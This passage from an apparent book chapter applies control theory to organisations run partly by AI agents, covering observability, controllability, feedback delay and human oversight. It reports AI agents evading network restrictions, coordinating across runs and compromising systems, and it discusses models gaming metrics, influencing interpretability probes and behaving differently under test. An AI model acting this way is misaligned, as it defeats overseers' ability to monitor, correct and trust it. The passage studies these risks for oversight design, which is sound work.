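The effect can be worse when people game the same measure that reveals hidden errors. Suppose the head of customer service rewards the refund department for receiving few complaints. The staff could make better decisions, or they could move the complaint form to a page that hardly anyone finds. Moving the form might reduce a from 0.2 to 0.01. The complaint figures would improve at first, but wrongly refused customers would become much harder to detect. An AI agent with authority over the website could do the same if its instructions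 rewarded a short queue, without intending to deceive anyone. A modeller should therefore ask whether a controller can change the measurements on which others judge it.

### Outcomes that never appear

A company never learns which of the applicants it rejected would have done well. Suppose 100 people apply, the company hires 20, and 15 of them do well. If only 5 of the 80 rejected applicants would have done well, the recruiter chose very well. If 60 of them would have, the rejected applicants were as good as those hired, and choosing at random would have worked just as well. The company's records are the same in both cases. In terms of the rank test, the quality of the rejected applicants has a weight of zero in every measurement.

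This matters more when the controller learns from experience. A recruiter who overrates graduates of one university hires several of them, sees disappointing work and changes her mind. If she underrates them, she hires none and never finds out. An AI agent that updates its selection rule from the performance of new employees has the same problem. Because both controllers discover when they have overrated a group but not when they have underrated it, a long record of successful hires is poor evidence that either of them treats applicants fairly. The company could check by accepting a few applicants at random, though it would make some bad hires.

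In the refund department, the missing outcomes are those of approved claims. A customer wrongly refused a refund may complain, but one who was paid for a false claim has no reason to. If the shop adjusted its agent only in response to complaints, the agent would gradually learn to pay everyone.

### The controller's own state

The team leader who watches the agent also has to infer the state of a second system, the agent itself. The agent may still be acting on a note in its memory about a surge that ended months ago, and the backlog won't necessarily show this.

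Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether language models are observable in the control theorist's sense, meaning that their internal state can be worked out from their output. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a window of recent text, then adds the new token to the window and drops the oldest one. If the window is the state, a reader who has seen as many new tokens as the window holds knows the whole state. Liu and colleagues proved this for models that select tokens without randomness, and added that a reader who sees the full text from the beginning can also identify the starting state.

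The result changes if part of the text is hidden. Providers often give a model a *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions the user doesn't see. Liu and colleagues tested two models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with 100 hidden prompts of one token each. They compared the models' responses, of up to 100 tokens, to the same visible sentence. The largest group of hidden prompts that led to identical text contained 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. The researchers also searched for the question that would reveal the most about GPT-2's hidden prompt. With that question, the largest group was smaller but still contained about 1% of 1,000 hidden prompts.

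These models are small and old, and real system prompts are much longer than one token. Many of the hidden tokens may have produced identical text because they didn't affect the answer. But an instruction can have no effect for months before it changes the agent's answers substantially. If the provider has told the refund agent to refuse more claims during the Christmas season, the team leader can't learn this from anything the agent writes in the autumn.

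Someone who can read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, is much better placed to check what it has seen. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations in the standard type of language model. In billions of comparisons across six models, they never found two prompts with the same activations. They also wrote a program that recovers the exact prompt from the activations. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the recorded activations, keeps that token, and continues with the next.

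The program needs the activations at every position in the text, and the proof doesn't cover models whose numbers have been deliberately rounded to save memory. But an investigator with those activations could recover the hidden prompt that the users in Liu and colleagues' paper could not infer. The same agent can therefore be observable to its provider but not to the shop that rents it. A modeller has to specify who the observer is, which a single arrow labelled "feedback" doesn't do.

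Some language models have a compact numerical state that resembles the state in Kalman's equations more closely. The survey *When control meets large language models* describes versions of one such design, Mamba, whose form makes the state observable. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) treats observability in Mamba as a matter of degree, which depends on how strongly the internal state affects the model's predictions. A measure of degree is closer to what the refund department needed than a yes-or-no answer.

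An investigator who recovers a model's full state, with every activation, also has to work out what those billions of numbers represent. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), a review, describes an attempt by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt to translate some activations into simple statements, such as that Greg works as a nurse, using probes. In three tests where something pushed the model towards unfaithful answers, such as misleading instructions hidden in its input, the probes were more faithful than the model's own output. Finding out why an agent refused a claim would require more than the names, countries and occupations in the review's example.

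A model may also be able to partly influence what a probe reads. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) found that models could sometimes shift their activations in a requested direction even when the experimenters chose the accompanying text. The effect was much smaller than when the models wrote the text themselves, but it suggests that internal measurements aren't automatically safe from the gaming that spoils external ones.

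Testing an agent's behaviour has limits too. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests may fail to identify a model's underlying aims if the model can respond to signs that it is being tested. Two models could then behave identically in every test and differently afterwards. The argument assumes that such a pair is possible, so it is not evidence that any particular agent is concealing something. The same limit applies to testing human managers who know when they will be audited.

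### Asking a controller for its reasons

The easiest way to learn about a controller's state is to ask. A team leader can explain why she closed 110 cases, and a colleague can question her about the details. But people forget, they don't always know what influenced them, and they may prefer reasons that make them look competent.

Many AI agents write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a necessary condition for learning anything from it. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning and O the output. The *conditional mutual information*, I(Z;O|X), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output to someone who already knows the prompt. Unless this quantity is positive, reading the reasoning can't help to predict what the agent will do, and even when it is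 positive, a reader with limited ability may still miss the useful information.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer without explaining it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a transformer, the standard type of language model, can achieve without the content of its chain of thought, regardless of its training. In experiments, erasing the chain reduced the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. The paper notes that these results do not require the chain to be faithful or readable by people, so the text might help a model reach its answer without meaning what a reader takes it to mean.

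An agent's explanation can also omit most of the computation behind a decision. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times before writing each token. In its construction, one visible token can summarise many consecutive steps, while the intermediate steps stay in the model's internal state. The length of an explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to how much computation went into the decision.

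An agent is easier to check than a person in one way, because an investigator can rerun it. Suppose the refund agent writes that it closed 110 cases because the forecasting tool predicted a quiet week. The shop can restore the agent's memory as it was that morning, change the forecast to a busy week and run the agent again, several times if its choices vary. If it still closes about 110 cases, the forecast probably wasn't the reason. The shop can't do this with the team leader, because it can't erase her memory of what she decided. It can only ask what she would have done with a busy forecast, and her answer is another explanation to check.

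The organisation can also rely less on explanations. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proposes an audit in which hidden reasoning can support a claim about an agent's work only if its relevant effect appears in an observable action or record. Under this rule, the refund agent would have to attach the receipt or policy clause it based a refusal on. The auditor could check that evidence without knowing what else had influenced the agent. A human clerk could work under the same rule.

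### Robodebt: errors that people could see

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an organisation can receive evidence of its errors and still fail to correct them. The scheme used an algorithm to look for welfare overpayments and issued thousands of incorrect debt notices. Unlike the silent customers in the refund example, people did complain. According to QUT, those responsible ignored the complaints and media reports, provided no human checks because they assumed the automation was infallible, and let political priorities override concerns about justice. The chapter includes legal oversight among the feedback loops that should have corrected the errors but failed or were bypassed.

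A tribunal ruling that cancels a debt, like a complaint to the Dutch welfare office, corrects only one decision unless somebody looks for a common cause. The ruling should be an excellent measurement because someone outside the agency has examined the case, but an agency that treats each ruling as an exception can obey them all and keep sending incorrect notices.

Even an agency that counts the appeals it loses can underestimate its errors. If one in a hundred people with an incorrect notice appeals and wins, 1,000 incorrect notices lead to ten rulings against the agency. An official who concludes that there were only ten errors has ignored *a*, the share of errors that come back to the agency as lost appeals.

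In Kalman's equations, y contains all the measurements, and a single observer is assumed to have them. In a large organisation, complaints may go to a call centre, rulings to the legal department and press reports to the communications office. The state may be observable from all of these together but not from what any one office receives. Robodebt's critics could see enough to know that something was wrong, but they didn't control the algorithm.

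### The OpenAI incident: a signal that nobody understood

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around restrictions on their network access, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise this account, which comes from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established.

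The engineers' sensor worked and had registered something real. In the rank test, a measurement can reveal a state because the observer already knows the equations that connect the two. An engineer who has never considered that separate agents might be working together has no such equation, and will probably look for a more ordinary explanation of a few unexpected connections. The feedback loop therefore had a delay of about two months that a diagram of its sensors would not have shown. Modellers should include the time a recipient needs to recognise a warning as well as the time the warning takes to arrive.

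Other organisations may hold similar evidence without knowing it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own past evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

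## Checking what the controllers can change, alone and together

Even if the refund department discovered every wrong refusal, it might not be able to reduce how many occur. The AI agent chooses how many cases the clerks close each day, and it has to use that single number to bring both the backlog and the wrong refusals to the levels the shop wants. Control theory has a test for whether this is possible.

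### The rank test for controllability

A system is *controllable* if some series of inputs can move its state from any value to any other in a finite time. The test resembles the one for observability. In x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), an input u changes the state by Bu after one day, by ABu after two days, and so on. The system is controllable if the matrix with the columns B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B has rank n, where n is the number of quantities in the state. A controller can then combine inputs on different days to move the state in n independent directions and reach any point.

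The refund department has two such quantities, the backlog (x1) and the undiscovered wrong refusals (x2). The table shows how one extra closure affects them.

| | Effect on x1 | Effect on x2 |
|---|---|---|
| After one day | −1 | b |
| After two days | −1 + ab | (1−a)b |

As before, a is the share of wrongly refused customers who complain each day, and b is the number of wrong refusals per extra closure. The two rows are independent if their determinant, a·b·(1−b), is not zero. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the determinant is 0.018, so the rows are independent and the department passes the check.

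It would fail if no wrongly refused customer ever complained (a = 0). Each extra closure would then take one case off the backlog and add b to the hidden group, so the sum b·x1 + x2 could never change. Clearing 100 requests would add 10 hidden wrong refusals, whether the agent or the team leader decided and however quickly the clerks worked. Without complaints, the department would also be unobservable, so the shop could neither see the wrong refusals nor reduce them.

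A second control input removes the limit. Suppose another clerk re-reads old refusals and pays v of the wrongly refused customers each day, so that x2(t+1) = x2(t) + b·u(t) − v(t). The department can now clear 100 requests and then find and pay the 10 customers it wrongly refused. Closures alone could not have achieved this, however much the agent improved.

The determinant is also zero if b is 1, because extra closures then only move customers from the queue to the hidden group. If b is zero, extra closures cause no wrong refusals, and the agent can't affect the hidden group. That group would still return to its normal size as customers complained. Engineers call such a system *stabilisable*, because any deviation the inputs can't affect shrinks to zero without them.

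### What a controllable department still cannot do

Suppose the backlog is 50 above normal, the number of wrong refusals is normal, and the agent has two days to bring both to normal. The equations have exactly one solution, in which the clerks close 378 cases on the first day and minus 122 on the second. Neither is possible, because only 350 cases are available on the first day and nobody can close a negative number.

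A slower plan works, in which the clerks close 156 cases on the first day and 100 a day after that. The backlog drops to 6 below normal while the hidden group rises to about 6 above. As those customers complain, both move back toward normal, and after two weeks each is within one case of its target. The rank test does not distinguish between the two plans because it sets no limit on the size of an input.

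Authority is one such limit. If the agent may close at most 110 cases a day, the same correction takes about six days. If it may close at most 100, it can never remove the surplus, although A, B and the determinant are unchanged. (Accountants use "controllability" for a separate question, whether it is fair to judge managers on results they could not influence.)

Reaching a state is also different from holding it. The head of customer service might want 30 undiscovered wrong refusals instead of the normal 50. The agent can reach 30 by slowing the clerks down, because they make fewer mistakes when they close fewer cases. But to stay at 30, the clerks can close only 60 cases a day, while 90 new requests and 6 complaints arrive, so the backlog grows by 36 a day. If the department can adjust only the number of closures, it can hold undiscovered wrong refusals only at 50. The second clerk's re-reading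 would change this too.

The test also assumes that an instruction will have the same effect tomorrow as today. People may not respond that consistently. *Control enactment in context* (McCarthy, O'Raghallaigh and colleagues, 2023) followed two projects in which several organisations designed medical software together. The researchers sat in on one project, a system for monitoring patients remotely, for six months, and on the other, a system for supporting decisions in an intensive care unit, for five. They grouped team members' responses to attempts at control into realignment, compliance, avoidance and manipulation, and found that people often changed their response as the manager adjusted to it.

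McCarthy and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming that the right controls produce the right behaviour. Two projects are too few to establish how common each response is, but they do show that B may depend on the controller's past actions. If the clerks tire of instructions to speed up and start refusing difficult claims unread, b might rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Each extra closure would then permanently remove 0.7 of a case from the department instead of 0.9, and cause three times as many wrong refusals. The agent's instructions would work less well in March than in January, partly because it had given so many.

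### When one controller sees and another acts

The rank tests pool everything that anyone can measure or change, but in an organisation, the person or agent with the information may lack the authority to act on it.

Suppose another department has a surplus of unanswered letters that grows by 10% a day, because customers who get no reply write again. If x is the surplus and u the change that staff make to it, then

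x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t)

An agent counts the letters but may not assign anyone to answer them, while the manager who can assign staff receives no figures. The department as a whole is observable and controllable, but no pair of rules, one for the agent and one for the manager, can be relied on to stop the backlog from growing.

The manager sees nothing, so she can only follow a schedule that doesn't depend on the surplus. Whether the surplus starts at 100 or 110, her schedule adds the same amounts. The gap between the two cases therefore grows by 10% a day whatever she does, from 10 to about 174 after 30 days. Her schedule might suit one of these starting points, but it can't suit both. The agent's intelligence makes no difference, because the agent can't act on what it knows.

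An accurate daily report solves the problem. If the manager removes k times the reported surplus, tomorrow's surplus is (1.1 − k) times today's. The surplus shrinks if k is between 0.1 and 2.1. If k is lower, the surplus grows faster than the manager removes it, and if k is higher, the manager overshoots by more each day.

*On the Stabilization of Decentralized Control Systems* (Wang and Davison, 1973) gives the general theory. It defines a *fixed mode* as a rate of growth or decay that stays the same whatever linear rules the separate controllers apply to their own measurements. Such controllers can stabilise a system if and only if every fixed mode is a rate of decay. For the letters, 1.1 is a fixed mode until somebody sends the report. Controllers can remove some fixed modes by varying their rules over time, but not this one, because the comparison of 100 with 110 holds for every rule.

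Similarly, caseworkers at the Dutch welfare office heard the complaints but could not change the program that caused some of the errors. A modeller should therefore list what each controller sees next to what it has the authority to change, and look for information that never reaches anyone who can act on it.

Controllers can also inform each other through their actions, and *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent sees a backlog exactly but can change it only with great effort. A team leader can then change the backlog without effort but has only an imprecise reading of it. Both want the backlog to end close to the target. If one controller did both jobs and remembered everything, the best rule would be linear, meaning that it would respond in proportion to the estimated error. Witsenhausen proved that the best rule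 need not be linear for two controllers who can't talk.

The agent can do better by rounding. Suppose it nudges every backlog to the nearest multiple of 50, and the team leader's reading is typically wrong by about 10. The team leader can then nearly always tell which multiple it is and remove the whole error. In a common benchmark version of the problem, the best linear rules have a loss of 0.96. Pushing the state to one of two values reduces the loss to 0.40. More than fifty years later, researchers were still looking for the best possible pair of rules.

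The agent's rounding looks wasteful to anyone who examines the agent alone, and it helps only because the team leader knows about it. Replacing either controller with another competent one may therefore make the results worse, for example if a new agent controls the backlog more precisely or if nobody tells a new team leader about the multiples of 50.

### The limit that delay sets

The manager's report on the letters was immediate. Most corrections in organisations respond to figures that are already old. Consider a backlog that changes only when someone corrects it:

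x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here k is the gain and d is the age, in days, of the figure that the correction responds to. The error dies out only if

0 < k < 2·sin(π/(2(2d+1)))

| Delay d | Gain must stay below | Length of the swing at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 2 | 2 days |
| 1 day | 1 | 6 days |
| 2 days | 0.62 | 10 days |
| 10 days | 0.15 | 42 days |

The service desk manager had a gain of 1, and her clerks came a day late. This put her exactly at the stability limit, so her queue never settled.

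As with pilots, the loop reaches its limit when corrections take effect half a cycle late. Figures that are ten days old delay corrections by about a quarter of the 42-day swing, and the backlog adds another quarter because it accumulates corrections over time.

Delay is more dangerous when the problem grows by itself. For the letters, any gain between 0.1 and 2.1 works if the report is immediate. If the report is a day old, the gain must be between 0.1 and 1. If it is ten or more days old, no fixed multiple of the reported surplus works, because any gain large enough to outpace the growth causes swings that get bigger.

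The manager could still succeed by working out today's surplus from the old report and her own instructions since then. But she can't respond to an unexpected increase in letters until she hears about it, and with a ten-day delay, the increase grows to about 2.6 times its original size before her first response takes effect. A better forecaster, human or artificial, would make fewer mistakes about the known part of the problem but would not shorten the delay.

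### Two controllers correcting the same error

Suppose the refund department's backlog is 50 above normal. Leaving complaints aside, the agent responds to day-old figures with a gain of 0.6. The limit on gain for that delay is 1, so the agent is safe. The team leader has the same report and the same gain, and would also be safe alone. The table shows what happens if both instruct the clerks.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
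|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 50 | 50 | 20 | −10 | −22 | −16 | −3 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Both controllers | 50 | 50 | −10 | −70 | −58 | 26 | 96 | 64 | −50 | −128 |
| Both, each allowing for all pending instructions | 50 | 50 | −10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two controllers' gains add up to 1.2, which is above the limit, so the swings grow. Testing each controller alone would not have revealed the problem. The figures would be the same for two agents or two people. A company can make a stable department unstable by adding an agent as a backup to a competent manager and letting both correct the same backlog.

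The simplest remedy is to halve both gains, which brings the total back to 0.6, or the shop can let only one controller correct the backlog. In the table's last row, both controllers keep their gains, but each first subtracts the corrections that the two have ordered but that have not yet taken effect. This subtraction works here only if each can see the other's instructions. Players in the Beer Game who ignore the supply line skip this step.

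### Slow people and fast agents

The agent and the team leader had the same delay, but a person who corrects an AI agent is usually much slower than the agent. Suppose an agent acts once a minute and a supervisor makes corrections based on figures that are an hour old. Measured in the agent's steps, the delay d is 60, and the gain must stay below 0.026. If she adjusts the process every minute, each adjustment can remove at most 2.6% of the error she sees.

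She can safely correct the whole error at once if she lets each correction take full effect before reading the figures again. The agent makes 60 decisions between one correction and the next. If a fault causes it to refuse two valid claims a minute, it will have refused 120 before her first correction arrives. An agent ten times as fast would have refused 1,200 in that hour, although its speed wouldn't change how strongly she can react per hour.

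The supervisor may also correct an error that no longer exists. Suppose her report shows a backlog 50 too high, but the agent saw the same surplus an hour ago and has already cleared it. If she orders extra closures, the backlog will fall below its target, and the agent will try to raise it again. It is therefore safer for her to change the agent's target than to add her own closures to the agent's.

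The relevant delay also depends on what she is correcting. Eslami and Yu give an agent separate delays for computing an action, getting results from tools, updating its parameters, switching strategy and revising its goal. An agent may respond to a new daily limit within seconds and still pursue last month's objective because it revises its goals only occasionally. Timing the agent's replies to messages measures only one of these delays.

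### Can people steer a generative model?

People mostly control an agent by writing to it, and they can't be sure what a given sentence will do, although the analysis so far has treated the effect of an instruction as known. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys three ways to steer a language model: choosing its input text, editing its parameters and changing its internal activations while it runs. The related-work review in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) notes that existing proofs of controllability rest on strong assumptions, and that work on prompts as control inputs has offered no guarantee of stability.

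Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, measure controllability instead of deriving it. They treat a conversation as a control process in which the user's messages are the inputs and some property of the model's reply is the output. The *reachable set* contains every output that some series of messages can produce from a given opening. A model is controllable on a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every opening. Since nobody can try every message, they draw messages at random and calculate how many trials are enough. If the property has N possible values, the number of trials m has to satisfy

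m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N)/log(1−p))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the trials will then have found every value that occurs with probability p or more.

For example, the refund shop may want to know whether ordinary instructions can lead its agent to approve a claim without a receipt. The outcome has two possible values, approved or not. With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the formula gives 368 trials. If none of them produces an approval, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of instructions drawn in the same way would produce one. The result holds however the model works inside, but it is weak evidence of what a fraudster could achieve by choosing his words carefully. Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees don't carry over to a different set of inputs, openings or measurements.

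In the main experiment, a user asked three small language models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the user told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, and gave the requested and actual scores. Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable from at least 90% of openings, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

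The feedback often made the models overshoot. A model told that its text was too informal would produce something much too formal, even though it had both numbers. In terms of the delay formula, it behaved like a controller with a gain above 1. The results also depended heavily on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and text of a given length on request, but responded poorly to requests for formality.

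A controllable model may still be hard to control. The definition requires only that suitable inputs exist, and somebody has to find them. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two problems. Let r measure how satisfied a user is with an output. The user's total shortfall is the sum of two gaps:

shortfall = (best r of any output − best r the model can produce) + (best r the model can produce − r the user gets)

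To isolate the second gap, the researchers had a model generate an image and then asked people to reproduce it by prompting the same model, so the target was always something the model could make. In 554 such tasks with ten image models, other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

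Much of the improvement did not come from feedback. Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images. With as many attempts as the person had, the model achieved 52% of the person's improvement from first attempt to best. Many users were apparently trying variations until one worked, which is closer to open-loop search than to control.

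A smaller test with five language models gave similar results. Users had to get a model to rewrite a headline in a particular style without using the words of the target headline. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and the last attempt beat the first about half the time. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may follow instructions much better. The ban on the target's words also made the task harder than most office work.

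Changing how users controlled the system helped more than practice did. In a further experiment with 500 people, some users picked from images that the system suggested instead of rewriting their prompts. Users improved more than twice as much with suggestions optimised by reinforcement learning as they did by rewriting prompts. For the refund department, this suggests giving the team leader a few settings with known effects, such as a maximum number of closures, as well as a box for typing instructions.

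### From impossibility theorems to uncontrollable AI

These experiments show that people control some models badly. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the much stronger claim that people can never fully control advanced AI, citing control theory as part of his evidence. He deliberately considers the worst case, a self-improving superintelligence. He accepts that a program that only plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, so his argument doesn't directly concern an agent that closes refund cases.

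His own proof starts from the order "Disobey!". An AI that obeys this order has disobeyed, and one that disobeys it has also failed to do as it was told, so no AI can carry out every order. This is correct, but equally true of a human clerk. The paradox shows that some orders contradict themselves, but not that an AI will fail to carry out the orders people need it to follow, such as an order to stop.

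Yampolskiy then turns to results from several fields, beginning with control theory. He points out that some systems, even fairly simple ones, are uncontrollable and some are unobservable. But whether a system passes the rank tests for these properties can depend on how it is set up. The refund department fails both tests when no customer complains and passes both when some do. Even when nobody complains, adding a second clerk can restore control. To apply these results to a superintelligence, someone would have to show that it fails the controllability test with every set of levers its designers could build, which Yampolskiy doesn't attempt.

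Yampolskiy also relies on Conant and Ashby's theorem, arguing that a regulator must be a model of what it regulates and that people can't model a superintelligence. But the theorem doesn't show that every good regulator is a model, and Virgo and colleagues note that research on artificial life has produced many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. A weaker version of Yampolskiy's concern still holds, because people might need a very good model of a system that looks for ways around their control. A trivial model is enough for a doorstop only because a door can't do that.

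Yampolskiy has a better argument from the law of requisite variety. An AI that can deal with an unpredictable world needs a huge range of responses, so restricting them also makes it less useful. But the law applies only to differences in outcomes that matter to the regulator. For example, a bank can prevent a trader from losing more than a million pounds without anticipating each trade. Yampolskiy also allows for a compromise in which people give up some capability in exchange for some control, and says that such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk.

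Yampolskiy also quotes results that limit how good control can be. Ashby pointed out that a regulator that responds only to errors can't be perfect. Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce the disorder of a system by at most one additional bit. Thermostats and autopilots are subject to both limits and work well enough, but Yampolskiy argues that where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". His conclusion depends on this premise much more than on the theorems, because someone who thinks a small remaining risk can be acceptable, as it is in aviation, can reject the conclusion without disputing any of the theorems.

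A similar dispute concerns Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is safe. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used this to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge points out that engineers need to reason about particular programs, which they can design to be easy to check. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The Centre adds that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice.

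Yampolskiy anticipates this objection. He estimates from attendance at a large machine learning conference that about 1% of AI researchers work on safety. He calculates that even if they were ten times as productive as the others, there would be a 91% chance that the first general AI came from people who had not designed it to be safe. That is a reason to worry about who builds AI, but a carelessly built AI is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking it.

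Yampolskiy also expects control to decline as capability rises. The experiments with generative models give this mixed support. Cheng and colleagues found that larger Qwen models were more controllable, across sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Vafa and colleagues found that people could steer an image model more accurately after the researchers restricted what it could produce, which is the trade-off Yampolskiy describes. However, DALL-E 3 was no harder to steer than the less capable DALL-E 2. None of these models was trying to avoid control, and all were far weaker than the systems he has in mind.

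The OpenAI agents that got around their network restrictions are closer to his concern. A rank test covers only the inputs and connections listed for it, so a test based on the engineers' diagram would have left out the routes the agents found.

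## Adding oversight of the controllers

In the refund department, the team leader watches the AI agent and can restrict it or switch it off. How much this protects customers depends on what she does, because someone who spends the day approving an agent's proposals may not be overseeing it.

### Oversight as control of the whole loop

Salgado-Criado distinguishes controllers from overseers, two roles that organisations often confuse. A controller influences the process directly, while an overseer watches the entire loop, including the controller, and has the authority to change or withdraw the controller when the loop stops working as intended. He calls oversight "meta-control" because the process the overseer controls is itself a control loop. Examples of overseers include a production manager who monitors a factory team that works with an AI program and a commercial director whose staff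 set prices with a model.

By this definition, a "human in the loop", who takes part in every decision, is not an overseer. Suppose the refund agent proposes a number of closures each morning, and the team leader must approve it before anything happens. The agent and the team leader together are the controller. Its delay includes the time she takes to read the proposal, and its gain depends on how much she trims the number. If she is tired and approves 150 closures when 110 would have been right, the controller has made an error, and nobody in the department has the job of noticing it.

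Salgado-Criado considers it a fundamental flaw to put a person in the loop merely to be accountable for everything the loop does. The person lacks the independence to judge the loop, and the arrangement can hide who really made the decisions. Other scholars use "oversight" more broadly. Laux, whom he cites, includes both influencing a decision and correcting it afterwards, whereas Salgado-Criado assigns influence over the decision to the controller. The distinction matters in practice because a company that counts its approvers as overseers believes it has a safeguard that it lacks.

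He describes two modes of oversight. In monitoring mode, the overseer watches indicators until one crosses a warning threshold. In response mode, the overseer can isolate certain cases, override decisions, steer the controller to a safe state or shut it down. The team leader might look at the backlog, the complaints and a sample of refusals every Friday and change nothing for months. When the sample shows that wrong refusals have doubled, she lowers the agent's daily limit. She leaves the queue to the agent, because a slow overseer who corrects the same error as a fast controller can make the loop unstable.

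### Interviews with ten managers

To find out how companies do this in practice, Salgado-Criado interviewed ten executives in Spain between March and May 2023, for about an hour each. Three directed data science, three worked in operations, two worked in commercial management, one directed research and one managed human resources. They worked for airlines, hotels, banks and retailers that used AI for tasks such as forecasting demand, setting prices and assessing risk. For comparison, he also interviewed a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist.

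In every case, the overseer was a person, mainly because the companies wanted someone to be accountable for the program's performance. If nobody at one level took the job, it passed to someone higher up.

Some managers also thought that people were better at weighing competing aims. At one hotel company, an algorithm chose photographs for online travel agencies and too often picked ones of young women in swimming pools. The photographs sold rooms, but the marketing staff adjusted the algorithm because the pictures did not suit the brand. At a retail chain, the algorithm maximised profit margins even when store managers needed to clear excess stock, so people had to change the model. Both algorithms met their goals, but the overseers changed the reference, which a controller with a fixed goal could not have done.

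The managers also said that when a model was new, they checked many cases and tended to trust it too little. Once it had proved reliable, they looked mostly at totals and risked trusting it too much.

Salgado-Criado acknowledges that ten interviews can suggest hypotheses but not test them. Only the bankers were responsible for applications that EU law classes as high-risk. The interviewees used "oversight" to mean anything from making decisions to handling exceptions, so he introduced terms from cybernetics to give everyone a common language. This means their answers are not independent evidence for his model. In early 2023, few companies had agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves, so today's managers might answer differently.

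### Whether the overseer has to be a person

Salgado-Criado argues that a company should specify what oversight must achieve before deciding who does it, although all the overseers he heard about were people. Ideally, the same specification would fit a human or a digital overseer. If machines are faster, cheaper, more reliable and more precise at an oversight task, he sees good reason to use them. Where neither kind is better in every respect, a combination may work best. He points out that a person who is ill, badly trained or under pressure from an unscrupulous manager may be less predictable than a program with fixed limits. Some systems, such as high-frequency trading, also change too quickly for people to watch unaided.

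This applies the interchangeability assumption to the overseer, where it needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the shop's specification requires someone to re-examine refusals and report any that the shop's policy does not support. A clerk who needs 20 minutes for each could examine about 24 a day, while an AI reviewer could read all of them. But if the shop builds the reviewer on the same language model as the agent, both may misunderstand the same clause of the policy. *The CASE Framework* calls this monoculture risk, in which agents that appear independent fail together because they share a model.

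Review can be much less effective when the reviewer shares the agent's misunderstandings. Suppose 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong and an independent reviewer misses a tenth of the errors, leaving 0.2% of decisions wrong. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind half of the errors, it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, leaving 1.1%, more than five times as many. Two clerks who learned the policy from the same trainer could fail in the same way. A different model or a person may therefore be worth using as the reviewer, even if slightly worse on average.

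Whoever oversees the controllers also needs an overseer. Salgado-Criado accepts this regress as part of how organisations work. An overseer and the loop below it form part of a larger loop, which a higher manager oversees, and so on up to the board of directors and then to regulators. If a level is missing, a higher one may do its work, but late and informally.

Adding levels of oversight brings diminishing returns, because the person at each new level is more independent of the agent but sees less of its work. If the team leader re-reads one in ten of the agent's refusals, her manager checks one in ten of those, and a director checks one in ten of the manager's, the director sees one refusal in a thousand.

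An alternative is to let overseers at different levels warn each other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses AI to evaluate job applicants. Recruiters, who deal with individual applicants, can ignore the AI's evaluation. A group that watches for patterns and a compliance group can each stop the evaluation software, and the compliance group also proposes remedies for unfairness. All three report to one another, so a recruiter who notices that the compliance group has missed something can tell the others. By Salgado-Criado's definition, a recruiter who replaces the AI's evaluation with her own is part of the controller, but she can still supply evidence to an overseer.

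Stafford Beer's model of organisations includes an *algedonic channel*, an emergency alarm that bypasses the management hierarchy to reach someone with the authority to act. A refund clerk could use it if the team leader kept ignoring bad samples. These arrangements don't end the regress, but they reduce the damage that one inattentive overseer can do.

### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

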